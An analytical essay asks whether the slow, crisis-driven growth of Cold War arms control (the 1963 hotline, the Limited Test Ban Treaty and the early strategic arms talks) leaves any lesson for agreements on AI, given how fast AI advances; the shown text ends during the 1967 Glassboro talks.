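# Cold War arms control learned from crises over decades: does AI leave time to do the same?

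## What the Cold War comparison claims

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union slowly agreed on ways to make nuclear war less likely, even as they armed against each other. Apart from a twelve-country treaty in 1959 that kept weapons out of Antarctica, their first agreements on nuclear danger came in 1963, 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. That year they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 they first limited the long-range missiles that each could fire at the other's homeland. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If governments take as long to agree about AI as they did about nuclear weapons, the systems in use when they sign will be many generations newer than the ones that first caused alarm.

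Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison drew the comparison in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). Kissinger had been Richard Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser during the first strategic arms talks. Arms control took decades to develop, they wrote, while AI is advancing and spreading "at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible". They argued that restraints therefore have to come before states build AI into their security systems, and they wanted the American and Chinese presidents to start talking that November. The historian Niall Ferguson went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), arguing that the two countries must "accelerate the history" of their own cold war and move straight to détente, a negotiated easing of tension.

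Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on how states test, deploy or use them, between states that remain rivals. The test ban is an example. Arms control is less ambitious than disarmament, on which the United States and the Soviet Union had long been deadlocked. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, the United States usually wanted inspection first and disarmament later, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and inspection later, if ever. Confidence-building measures, such as the 1963 hotline, advance notice or rules of conduct, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons or capabilities.

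A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. A scare is any event that makes a danger vivid to decision-makers, whether a near miss, an accident or a demonstration. People who write about AI often call a scare a "warning shot".

### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the comparison comes to this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union learned nuclear restraint; they did not begin with it.
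2. Scares drove the learning.
3. The learning took years.
4. AI changes too much in that many years for governments to learn the same way.
5. So safeguards against an AI disaster must be ready before the crisis.

Premise 5 is the conclusion, and it depends on all the others. The Cuban missile crisis and the strategic arms talks, the subjects of the next two sections, bear on premises 1 to 3. Premise 2 also has to be consistent with the agreements on Antarctica, outer space and incidents at sea, which came without a great crisis, and with two scares of the 1980s, the Able Archer exercise and the Chernobyl accident. The AI scares of 2026 and the channel for AI incidents between the United States and China allow a first check of premise 3 outside the nuclear field. Premise 4 depends on how much AI advances in the time an agreement takes. That question and the safeguards that premise 5 calls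 for each have their own section.

The historical premises are reasonably well supported. In *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, Miller describes a nuclear order that states built gradually over half a century, spurred by the crises and near misses of the early Cold War. In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, was still urging the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their "extravagant contest in strategic weapons". States developed most of the elaborate arms control system in the 25 years after that appeal.

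How long the learning took depends on the starting date. The 1963 hotline came 18 years after Hiroshima, 14 years after the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It helps to separate response time from groundwork time. Response time runs from a scare to a signed agreement or a working safeguard. Groundwork time is how long people had discussed or negotiated a proposal before the scare that helped get it adopted. Optimists about AI can point to the short response time in 1963, while pessimists will ask how much groundwork preceded it and whether anyone has done as much for AI.

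There is also a rival explanation for the delay that gives learning little role. Ferguson argues that the Soviets did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. If so, the 1972 date reflects an arms build-up at least as much as a change of mind. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison give some evidence against this explanation. They note that the two powers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, while each was still seeking superiority.

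Ferguson argues that China should want talks now because it is behind and has reason to fear an American strike, perhaps a cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the Soviets, who avoided talks because they were behind. He explains the difference by arguing that Washington shows far less self-restraint today than it did under Truman, which is a judgement about present leaders and depends little on Cold War timing.

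### What it means for a state to learn

The word "learn" in premise 1 needs explaining, because a state has no mind. Later writers build on the account that Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, gave in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987). In simple learning, a government whose policy works badly tries another way to reach the same goal. For example, an air force might add a second check to its warning computers after a false alarm. In complex learning, a government comes to understand cause and effect differently and rethinks the goal as well. For example, it might forgo missile defences because it has come to believe that a rival who fears for its own deterrent is more likely to strike first.

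The distinction between simple and complex learning matters for premise 3. There is no obvious reason why simple learning should take decades, since governments can install a telephone line without thinking differently about their rivalry. If complex learning was the slow part of the Cold War record, then rapid AI progress threatens ambitious agreements much more than modest ones. Salik (2015), in a doctoral thesis on nuclear learning in Pakistan, adds that simple and complex learning may begin together and run in parallel.

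Nye looked at five areas of the nuclear relationship: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's deterrent forces. The two powers learned more in some areas than in others. No overall set of rules governed their relations, but rules did take hold on particular issues, where rules and learning affected each other. "Restraint" therefore covers several things, and anyone making a claim about how long it took should specify which one they mean.

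Salik reports that Jeffrey Knopf, who extended Nye's work, distinguished five levels of learning, which are learning by individuals, organisations, governments and states, and learning between states. When an official retires, the successor may have to relearn what the official knew unless the organisation has written it into its procedures. Nye thought frequent turnover in government was a real weakness for this reason.

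Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, puts most weight on learning that rivals share as a way to avoid war. Knopf separates factual learning, about what the weapons physically do, from inferential learning, about what follows for policy. People who agree on the facts still draw different inferences. Some conclude that states must abolish the weapons, some that they must arrange their forces so that nobody gains by striking first, and some that superiority is worth having. Stability is more likely when the leaders of all the relevant states put it first. A scare does not bring this about if it frightens only one government or if two governments draw opposite lessons from it.

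India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, are an example of how this goes wrong. Khan and Jacobs (2014) argue in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* that crises repeatedly interrupted nuclear learning in the decade after the tests. The two countries drew different and exaggerated lessons from their military standoff of 2001–2002. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani policy, and Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and its nuclear weapons had deterred India. Some observers thought events in those years followed one another too quickly for adequate learning. This is close to premise 4, except that the crises came too fast rather than the technology, which was half a century old. The two governments did make a concerted effort at détente from 2003, but the Mumbai terrorist attacks of 2008 ended it.

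Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson from a scare. Nye's example, which Salik retells, is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Khrushchev concluded from it that Kennedy would be weak in any future crisis, and went on to provoke the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, finds that inferences from past experience often influence policy far more than ordinary rules of evidence would allow. Truman invoked the lessons of Munich over Korea, as did Eden over Suez and Johnson over Vietnam. The same caution applies to the Cold War comparison, which is also an inference from a vivid period of history.

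Scholars disagree about whether leaders need a shock to change their beliefs. *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev, sets out three theories. Leaders may adjust continually to their latest successes and failures, they may hold rigid beliefs until a war or severe crisis changes them, or experts with enough standing may persuade them. Some scholars use the third theory to explain the influence of nuclear scientists on both superpowers. Weil concludes that the second best explains Khrushchev, who changed course after the Cuban missile crisis. A single thesis about one leader is weak support for premise 2. The theory about experts matters most here, because if persuasion is enough, governments need not wait for a crisis.

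### What a crisis supplies

The political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how subjects rise to the top of the agenda in Washington, described problems, proposals and politics as three largely independent streams. Officials notice some problems and neglect others. Specialists work on their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Elections and changes in the public mood follow their own timetable. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A crisis can open a window by forcing busy people to attend to a problem, but it seldom produces the solution. Officials in a hurry take up what specialists have already worked out, and if nothing suitable exists, the window tends to close as attention moves on or the people in office change.

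If responses are quick only where the groundwork took a long time, and AI leaves little time after a scare, then the groundwork has to be done before the scare. This is the best reason for thinking that premise 5 follows from the other premises.

Knopf's research on protest fits Kingdon's picture, but it complicates premise 2. Protests against fallout from nuclear tests led the Eisenhower administration to make a halt to testing its top priority in arms talks, though Eisenhower had preferred other ideas. In the 1980s, the nuclear freeze movement pushed the Reagan administration into talks with the Soviets earlier than it had intended. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. So public pressure and scares could both put arms control on the agenda, but the content came from elsewhere.

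A ready solution is not enough without political support. After Hiroshima the problem was plain to everyone, and by 1946 American officials had a detailed plan to place all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. But the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In Kingdon's terms, the politics was missing. Anyone who prepares AI safeguards in advance faces the same difficulty, because a proposal that locks in one country's lead is unlikely to look fair to the country behind.

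### How far the analogy has been useful

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and mostly software, that private companies lead its development, that other states find it hard to monitor, and that it advances quickly. They also argue that there is no agreement about AI's risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. This last difference bears on premise 2, because governments can learn from a scare only if they accept the risk it revealed.

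Hatz's main finding is that much of this literature doesn't depend on a close likeness between AI and nuclear weapons. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have considered such measures before. The finding deserves some caution because the review covered only works that already drew on the nuclear case. Still, it suggests that it is sensible to use the Cold War record more as a source of questions about timing and preparation than as a source of institutions to copy.

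Kissinger and Allison use the comparison in much this way. They stress that companies develop AI, that other states cannot count it as they count warheads, and that it advances too quickly for slow negotiation. They also reject the most sweeping proposals, such as abolishing AI or placing it under a global governing body, because they see them as repeats of nuclear-age plans that failed because they would have required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They still draw on the Cold War as an example of deadly rivals finding some common interests.

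Premise 4 rests on a difference in speed, which is easier to assert than to measure. Ferguson cites the AI company Anthropic's estimate that within six to eighteen months others, including makers of freely available models, would match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Other writers imagine a century of technical progress in a decade. Hatz sees a smaller sign of rapid change in the research itself. Early studies looked mostly to the 1940s, when scientists were trying to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist. Recent ones look more to the treaties and inspectorates of later decades, and the most relevant analogy may be changing faster than scholars can study it.

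## The Cuban missile crisis and the two agreements of 1963

In October 1962 American reconnaissance planes photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba for nuclear missiles. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The hotline agreement followed in June 1963 and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August.

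The Cuban missile crisis deserves most of the credit for the hotline. Its part in the test ban is harder to establish, because diplomats had been negotiating a ban for years before the crisis and stayed deadlocked for months after it. The usual account credits the crisis with both agreements. If that account is right, the crisis is the best example for premise 2, that scares drove the learning. It would also encourage anybody worried about time, since nine months is quick.

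### Slow messages and events out of control

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line to each other. Their letters went through embassies, whose staff had to translate, encode and decode them. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded cables by Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges during the crisis took up to seven hours. According to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013), the Americans needed more than 12 hours to process one message from Khrushchev.

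The delays mattered most on 26 and 27 October. Khrushchev sent a long letter offering to remove the missiles from Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. Before the Americans could reply, a tougher message arrived that also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could only guess why the terms had changed. Khrushchev might have been bargaining, or his colleagues might have overruled him. Kennedy answered the first letter and ignored the second, as Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* recounts. Both leaders also turned to the news media, according to *Washington-Moscow Direct Communications Link or Hotline* (2012). A radio broadcast reached the other capital faster than a cable.

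The two leaders were also losing control of military events. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane without authority from Moscow. The same day another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. At sea, American destroyers dropped signalling charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

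A faster line would have helped with some of this. Kennedy could have told Khrushchev within minutes that the plane over Siberia had lost its way. But no line between the leaders would have stopped the officers who fired in Cuba, because Khrushchev did not know what they were about to do. The hotline made communication faster, but when forces did something their leader had not ordered, it could only help him explain it afterwards.

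### How an old idea became the hotline

Several people had thought of a direct line well before the crisis. The strategist Thomas Schelling proposed one in 1958, and one appears in Peter Bryant's thriller *Red Alert*. Also in 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss ways of preventing surprise attack, but the meeting ended without a result. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes the arms control efforts of those years as fruitless, because the two governments saw different dangers and wanted different things.

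By the summer of 1962 both governments had formally proposed better communication between their leaders. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States asked for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government on 18 April 1962, and the Soviet Union added a similar request to its own proposals on 16 July. Each request was part of a draft treaty on general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest. Since nobody expected such a treaty soon, the two governments were not close to agreeing on a direct line.

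Kennedy did not think a direct line was urgent either. A week after the Soviet proposal, a reporter asked him whether he was making progress towards a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. Kennedy said he was not, because "the problem is not at the present time communications" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He added that the two sides understood each other but disagreed. Three months later, during the missile crisis, he was trying to work out which of Khrushchev's letters to believe.

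On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis ended, the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war through "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". Its proposals included a direct link between capitals for emergencies. As FAS explains, the important change was that governments could now adopt the measures together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller reports that this surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis. The two governments signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

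The response time was therefore just under eight months to a signed agreement and ten months to a working line. The groundwork time was at least four years, counting from 1958, although the idea made no progress for most of that time. Little technical work remained. Neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and each ran the equipment on its own territory. In Nye's terms, this was simple learning.

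The hotline was a telegraph link, not the red telephone shown in films. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes a cable circuit that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The American end was in the Pentagon. Washington sent messages in English and Moscow in Russian. Each side's machines printed the messages in code, and the recipients decoded and translated them. The hotline made communication faster, but sending a message still took minutes. The two governments deliberately left out voice because leaders on a telephone would have depended on hurried translation, while a printed text gave them time to read and think. Kennedy also feared, according to *Time*, that a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

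### What leaders sent over the line

Leaders have used the hotline sparingly, and no government has published a full list of the occasions. The most revealing is the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington backed Israel and Moscow backed the Arab states. The two sides exchanged about twenty messages, which are now public. President Johnson used the hotline to assure the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted a ceasefire. FAS cites the war as evidence of the hotline's value, because the Americans used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about their fleet's movements.

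The messages of 10 June are less reassuring. Kosygin complained that Johnson's information about Israel halting its operations in Syria "is not borne out". He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson decided he had to look tough and ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The danger passed, at least partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment.

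That judgement may be slightly unfair to the hotline. Kosygin would have wanted to threaten Johnson with or without it, and a threat that arrives quickly and clearly may be safer than one that arrives twelve hours late, after the other side has acted on a guess. Still, the hotline did not make either man more conciliatory. The two governments also had not used it in the weeks before the war, when tension was rising and a calming message might have done the most good.

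American leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow that was meant, Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, "to keep up the pressure". After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter used the hotline to send what he described as the toughest message of his presidency. A hotline can be used to send threats as readily as reassurance, and a government could also use one to deceive its rival.

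A leader who answers a hotline message within the hour may be doing so without the best information his own government has. Miller cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon on the 1967 war, which found that leaders did not take account of an important meeting between diplomats because ordinary reports travelled too slowly to keep up with the hotline. Strategists also hoped that the line would help limit or end a nuclear war, but in 1991 the analyst Desmond Ball judged that it would not survive a strategic nuclear exchange.

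Despite this, the two governments never closed the hotline. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978, later added fax machines, and replaced the system with e-mail in 2008. Other pairs of rivals copied the idea, including India and Pakistan, and the United States and China. The hotline was a cheap and modest confidence-building measure that gave leaders who wanted to avoid war a quicker way to tell each other so.

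### Eight years of talks about nuclear tests

The test ban was a bigger commitment for both governments, because it would limit what they could do with their weapons. The push for a ban began with a different scare, in 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The test, called Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected 8. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. A later official analysis found that such a bomb could contaminate about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. People in many countries began to protest against testing.

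The Soviet Union proposed a test ban in May 1955. As Kimball and Boese explain in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003), the proposal was part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases, which the United States was bound to refuse. At that time, both sides made proposals mostly for propaganda. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957, but with conditions that the Soviets were just as certain to reject.

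Negotiations became serious in the summer of 1958, when scientists from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. That autumn, without a nuclear crisis to prompt them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted nearly three years.

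The negotiators could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and readings from instruments in another country did not always distinguish the two. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send a team to the site of any suspicious tremor. The Soviets disliked having foreigners look around and suspected that the teams would be spies. Khrushchev later gave a more practical reason, writing that if inspectors had come in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

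An American mistake made the dispute worse. Burr and Montford, in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a collection of declassified documents, trace it to underground tests that the United States conducted in late 1958. An Air Force office concluded from these tests that earthquakes resembling small explosions were much more common in the Soviet Union than the Geneva scientists had thought. American negotiators therefore announced in January 1959 that the agreed monitoring system was inadequate. The Soviets called this a diversion and challenged the figures. They were right that the figures were wrong, but the work was so secret that Americans took several years to find the error. Meanwhile the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in an enormous cavern. The cavern would need a volume of about a million cubic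 metres for a 10-kiloton bomb, so the scheme was hardly practical, but the theory was sound, and opponents of a ban used it effectively.

Even so, the governments came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. They had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time while their scientists worked together on better detection. Eisenhower and Khrushchev still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension, and planned to do so at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and both the summit and the deal collapsed. A frightening or humiliating incident can ruin a chance for agreement as well as create one.

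The idea of leaving out underground tests, which eventually produced the treaty, came up again and again:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | Eisenhower offers a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to 50 km | Khrushchev holds out for a ban on all tests |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offer an atmospheric ban without inspections | Khrushchev refuses within a week |
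| November 1961 | The Soviet Union offers a ban in the atmosphere, under water and in space, with an indefinite halt underground and no inspections | The United States and Britain refuse |
| August 1962 | The United States and Britain offer a treaty covering the atmosphere, water and space, alongside a draft ban on all tests | The Soviet Union refuses both |
| July 1963 | Khrushchev calls for a ban in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Negotiators agree on a text in ten days |

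The refusal of September 1961 came days after the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. In October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric ones the following April. In 1962 the four nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record for a single year.

### How the treaty came together in ten days

The Cuban crisis did not break the deadlock at once. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would accept inspections after all, two or three a year. The Americans wanted eight to ten, though Kennedy had authorised his negotiators to settle for five. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would do. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Two months after a crisis full of misread messages, the leaders were again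 misreading each other. A teletype link would not have prevented this misunderstanding, because it arose from a face-to-face conversation.

James Goodby, an American diplomat who worked on the ban, told ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that the Americans asked the Soviets what an inspection team would be allowed to do. They asked because the Senate might accept fewer inspections if each one was thorough enough. The Soviets refused to discuss it. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and through most of that spring he refused to consider a limited ban.

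Kennedy and Macmillan kept writing to Khrushchev, and in June all three agreed to hold talks in Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, he supported a ban that excluded underground tests. When the American and British envoys met him on 15 July, he ruled out even one inspection, so they turned to the limited ban. The negotiators agreed on a text on 25 July, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

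The negotiators worked quickly because most of the drafting was already done. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had written the limited treaty in the summer of 1962, working through five drafts with the British. It had then been on the table for nearly a year, so all the negotiators knew its main provisions. By Goodby's account, the Soviets accepted it with very minor changes. Burr and Montford describe some harder bargaining over a clause allowing countries to withdraw, and over a non-aggression pact that the Soviets wanted and the Americans put off.

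The response time, from the end of the Cuban crisis to a signed treaty, was just over nine months. The groundwork time was eight years if counted from the first Soviet proposal for a test ban, four years from the first Western offer of an atmospheric ban, and eleven months from a complete draft. This is very close to Kingdon's description of how policy gets made. The ten days in Moscow were only a small part of the work.

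### What the governments gained and gave up

Leaving underground tests out of the treaty let the governments avoid their unresolved dispute over inspections, because other kinds of tests were much easier to detect from abroad. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris across borders and produces sound waves that distant instruments can pick up. American acoustic sensors detected the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. Each country could check on the other with its own equipment, so Khrushchev did not have to let inspectors in.

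The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which mattered a great deal for public health. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. China and France refused to sign the test ban treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964, did so until 1980.

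The treaty did much less to limit the arms race. The superpowers went on testing underground for three decades, and some of those explosions still leaked radioactive material across borders, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). To win support at home, Kennedy also had to make concessions to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, who could have defeated the treaty in the Senate by testifying against it. They agreed to back it in exchange for an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The readiness programme alone cost at least 1.6 billion dollars and lasted until 1993. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate in August 1963 that the treaty could even widen the American lead, because the United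 States was better at testing underground.

Few people foresaw that ending the fallout, which had driven the protests, would also end much of the pressure on governments to go further. Kimball and Boese partly blame this loss of pressure for the long wait for a ban on all tests, which governments finished negotiating only in 1996 and which has never entered into force. A partial agreement can use up the public concern that a fuller one would need, and this one probably did, though it's possible that nothing better was available in 1963.

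### Whether Cuba caused both agreements

There is good evidence that the crisis led to the hotline. In July 1962 Kennedy saw no need for a direct line, and the Soviets would discuss one only as part of a disarmament plan. By the following April both had changed their minds, and it is hard to name anything else in those months that would explain the change. The crisis had exposed the fault that the hotline was supposed to fix. The two governments were already on record in favour of better communication and might have set up a line eventually, but before the crisis they were in no hurry.

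The crisis's effect on the test ban is less clear. The American side needed little persuading, since McNamara had advised Kennedy around July 1962 that a ban would probably favour the United States, and the West had offered the limited treaty two months before the crisis. Any effect must therefore have been mainly on Soviet policy. But Khrushchev kept refusing the limited treaty for more than six months after the crisis, which makes that explanation harder to support. Historians have suggested several other causes.

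One explanation is the fear of fallout. The Nuclear Museum quotes Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, who call the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about the damage from testing. Protest helped to bring about the testing pause of 1958, and it explains why a ban on atmospheric tests was worth having even without a ban on underground ones. It explains less well why the treaty came in 1963. People had worried about fallout since 1954, and traces had turned up in American wheat and milk in 1959, yet the nuclear powers tested more in 1962 than ever before. Public opinion was also divided. The JFK Library cites a Gallup poll from July 1961 in which Americans favoured resuming tests by two to one.

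Fear of a West German nuclear weapon gave the Soviets a reason to want the test ban, since a country that signed it would find it much harder to develop one. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg in arguing that this fear was also largely why Khrushchev had pressed the West over Berlin. In the treaty talks, the two powers reached an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. Kennedy had been considering such a bargain since 1961. Scholars still dispute whether West Germany wanted the bomb, but the Soviet fear was real. On this account, Cuba still matters because Khrushchev's failure there persuaded him to stop using confrontation to get what he wanted.

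China may explain the date best. Soviet relations with China had been worsening for years, and in July 1963 a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow attacking Soviet policy at nearly the same time as the test-ban talks. The British ambassador in Washington had predicted in June that a test ban would depend on how the Chinese talks went. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on an issue people cared about. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador much the same at a party. If reconciliation with China was out of the question, Khrushchev had less to lose by signing with the West. But he showed no interest when Harriman hinted at joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme.

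Weil argues that the crisis changed Khrushchev's own beliefs, and found this a stronger explanation than the nuclear balance, relations with China or Soviet domestic politics. Goodby also thought there was a lot to the view that looking "down the atomic barrel" had made both leaders want to act. Cuba may well have convinced Khrushchev that confrontation was too dangerous, but his record on inspections suggests that he still thought openness was unsafe. He offered two or three inspections in December 1962 and withdrew the offer in July 1963.

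These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to choose between them. Fallout made an atmospheric ban attractive, Germany and China gave Khrushchev reasons to sign one, and Cuba made both leaders keener to reach some agreement. A CIA briefing to the Joint Chiefs on 30 July 1963 listed a similar mix of reasons: the spread of nuclear weapons, hostility to China, and an easing of tension in Europe that would allow cuts in defence spending. A limited ban might still have come without the Cuban crisis, since the Soviets had offered a version in November 1961, but it is hard to say when. The test ban therefore supports only a weaker form of Premise 2, in which the scare hastens an agreement that other interests already favour.

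### The opposite lesson

Khrushchev and Kennedy learned restraint from the crisis, but others in both governments drew different lessons. Many Soviet officials concluded that their country had backed down because it was weaker. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and the Americans had several times as many. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, more than the United States, which had stopped at 1,054 in 1967.

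Cuba was not the only cause of the build-up. The Soviet government had approved development of the R-36, one of its main missiles, in April 1962, six months before the crisis. Khrushchev already knew about the gap, since he wanted to hide his weakness from inspectors. In July 1963 he was still telling Harriman that he wanted a freeze on military spending. But his colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly for his gambles abroad, and his successors spent more freely on missiles. This fits Nye's worry about turnover in government, because the man who had been most frightened in 1962 was out of office within two years. His successors inherited the humiliation of the crisis more readily than his fear of another one.

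Americans had reasons to learn the wrong lesson too. Very few of them knew about the promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, so it looked as though Khrushchev had given way to firmness alone. Kennedy knew about it but still told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in November 1962 that the United States had prevailed because of its "superior conventional and nuclear forces". Cameron finds that by the time of the test ban, Kennedy privately understood that even an American first strike could not prevent terrible damage in return. Yet superiority was useful for reassuring Adenauer and sceptics at home, and his administration kept promising to maintain it.

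Success also encouraged officials to think that they were good at crises. If careful pressure and clear signals had worked on Khrushchev, they might work elsewhere, and some of the same advisers later hoped that gradually increasing the bombing of North Vietnam would persuade its leaders to give in. Johnson's order to the Sixth Fleet in 1967 was also meant to signal resolve. Miller attributes the escape of 1962 to "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck". The more people credit skill over luck, the more they will expect to manage the next crisis rather than try to avoid it. Those who survive a near miss can't easily tell which saved them, because it looks much the same to them either way.

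Knopf's condition for stability, that the leaders of every relevant state must put it first, was thus only partly met. The two governments agreed that they needed to communicate faster and that fallout was bad for everyone. But they also drew lessons about the value of having more missiles that led both to keep building, and neither 1963 agreement limited how many they could have.

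## Strategic arms talks and the multiple-warhead missile

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their missiles until May 1972. While the two countries prepared for and held the talks, the United States tested and deployed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), one of several warheads on a single missile, each aimed at its own target. This weapon undermined the limits before they were signed, and neither of the 1972 agreements restricted it.

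This case supports premise 4 more than any other Cold War case, since the technology changed faster than the diplomats could agree. Lack of time was only part of the problem, though. American officials proposed a ban while each side could still have checked that the other was obeying it, but President Nixon did not want one.

### Almost three years before the talks opened

By 1966 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to shoot down warheads aimed at Moscow. Such a defence can make a rival less secure. A country deters attack by being able to retaliate, but even a modest defence could stop the few missiles it might have left after a first strike. The rival is therefore likely to build more missiles. President Johnson was under pressure to build an American ABM system too, but he tried negotiation first. On 21 January 1967 he wrote to Premier Kosygin to propose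 talks on curbing the arms race. Kosygin replied on 27 February that his government was prepared to exchange views, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

Johnson and Kosygin met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that Kosygin stonewalled or changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up strategic arms. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had not authorised him to bargain. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up first. American officials expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1968, roughly half the American number. After Glassboro, Johnson approved a limited ABM system.

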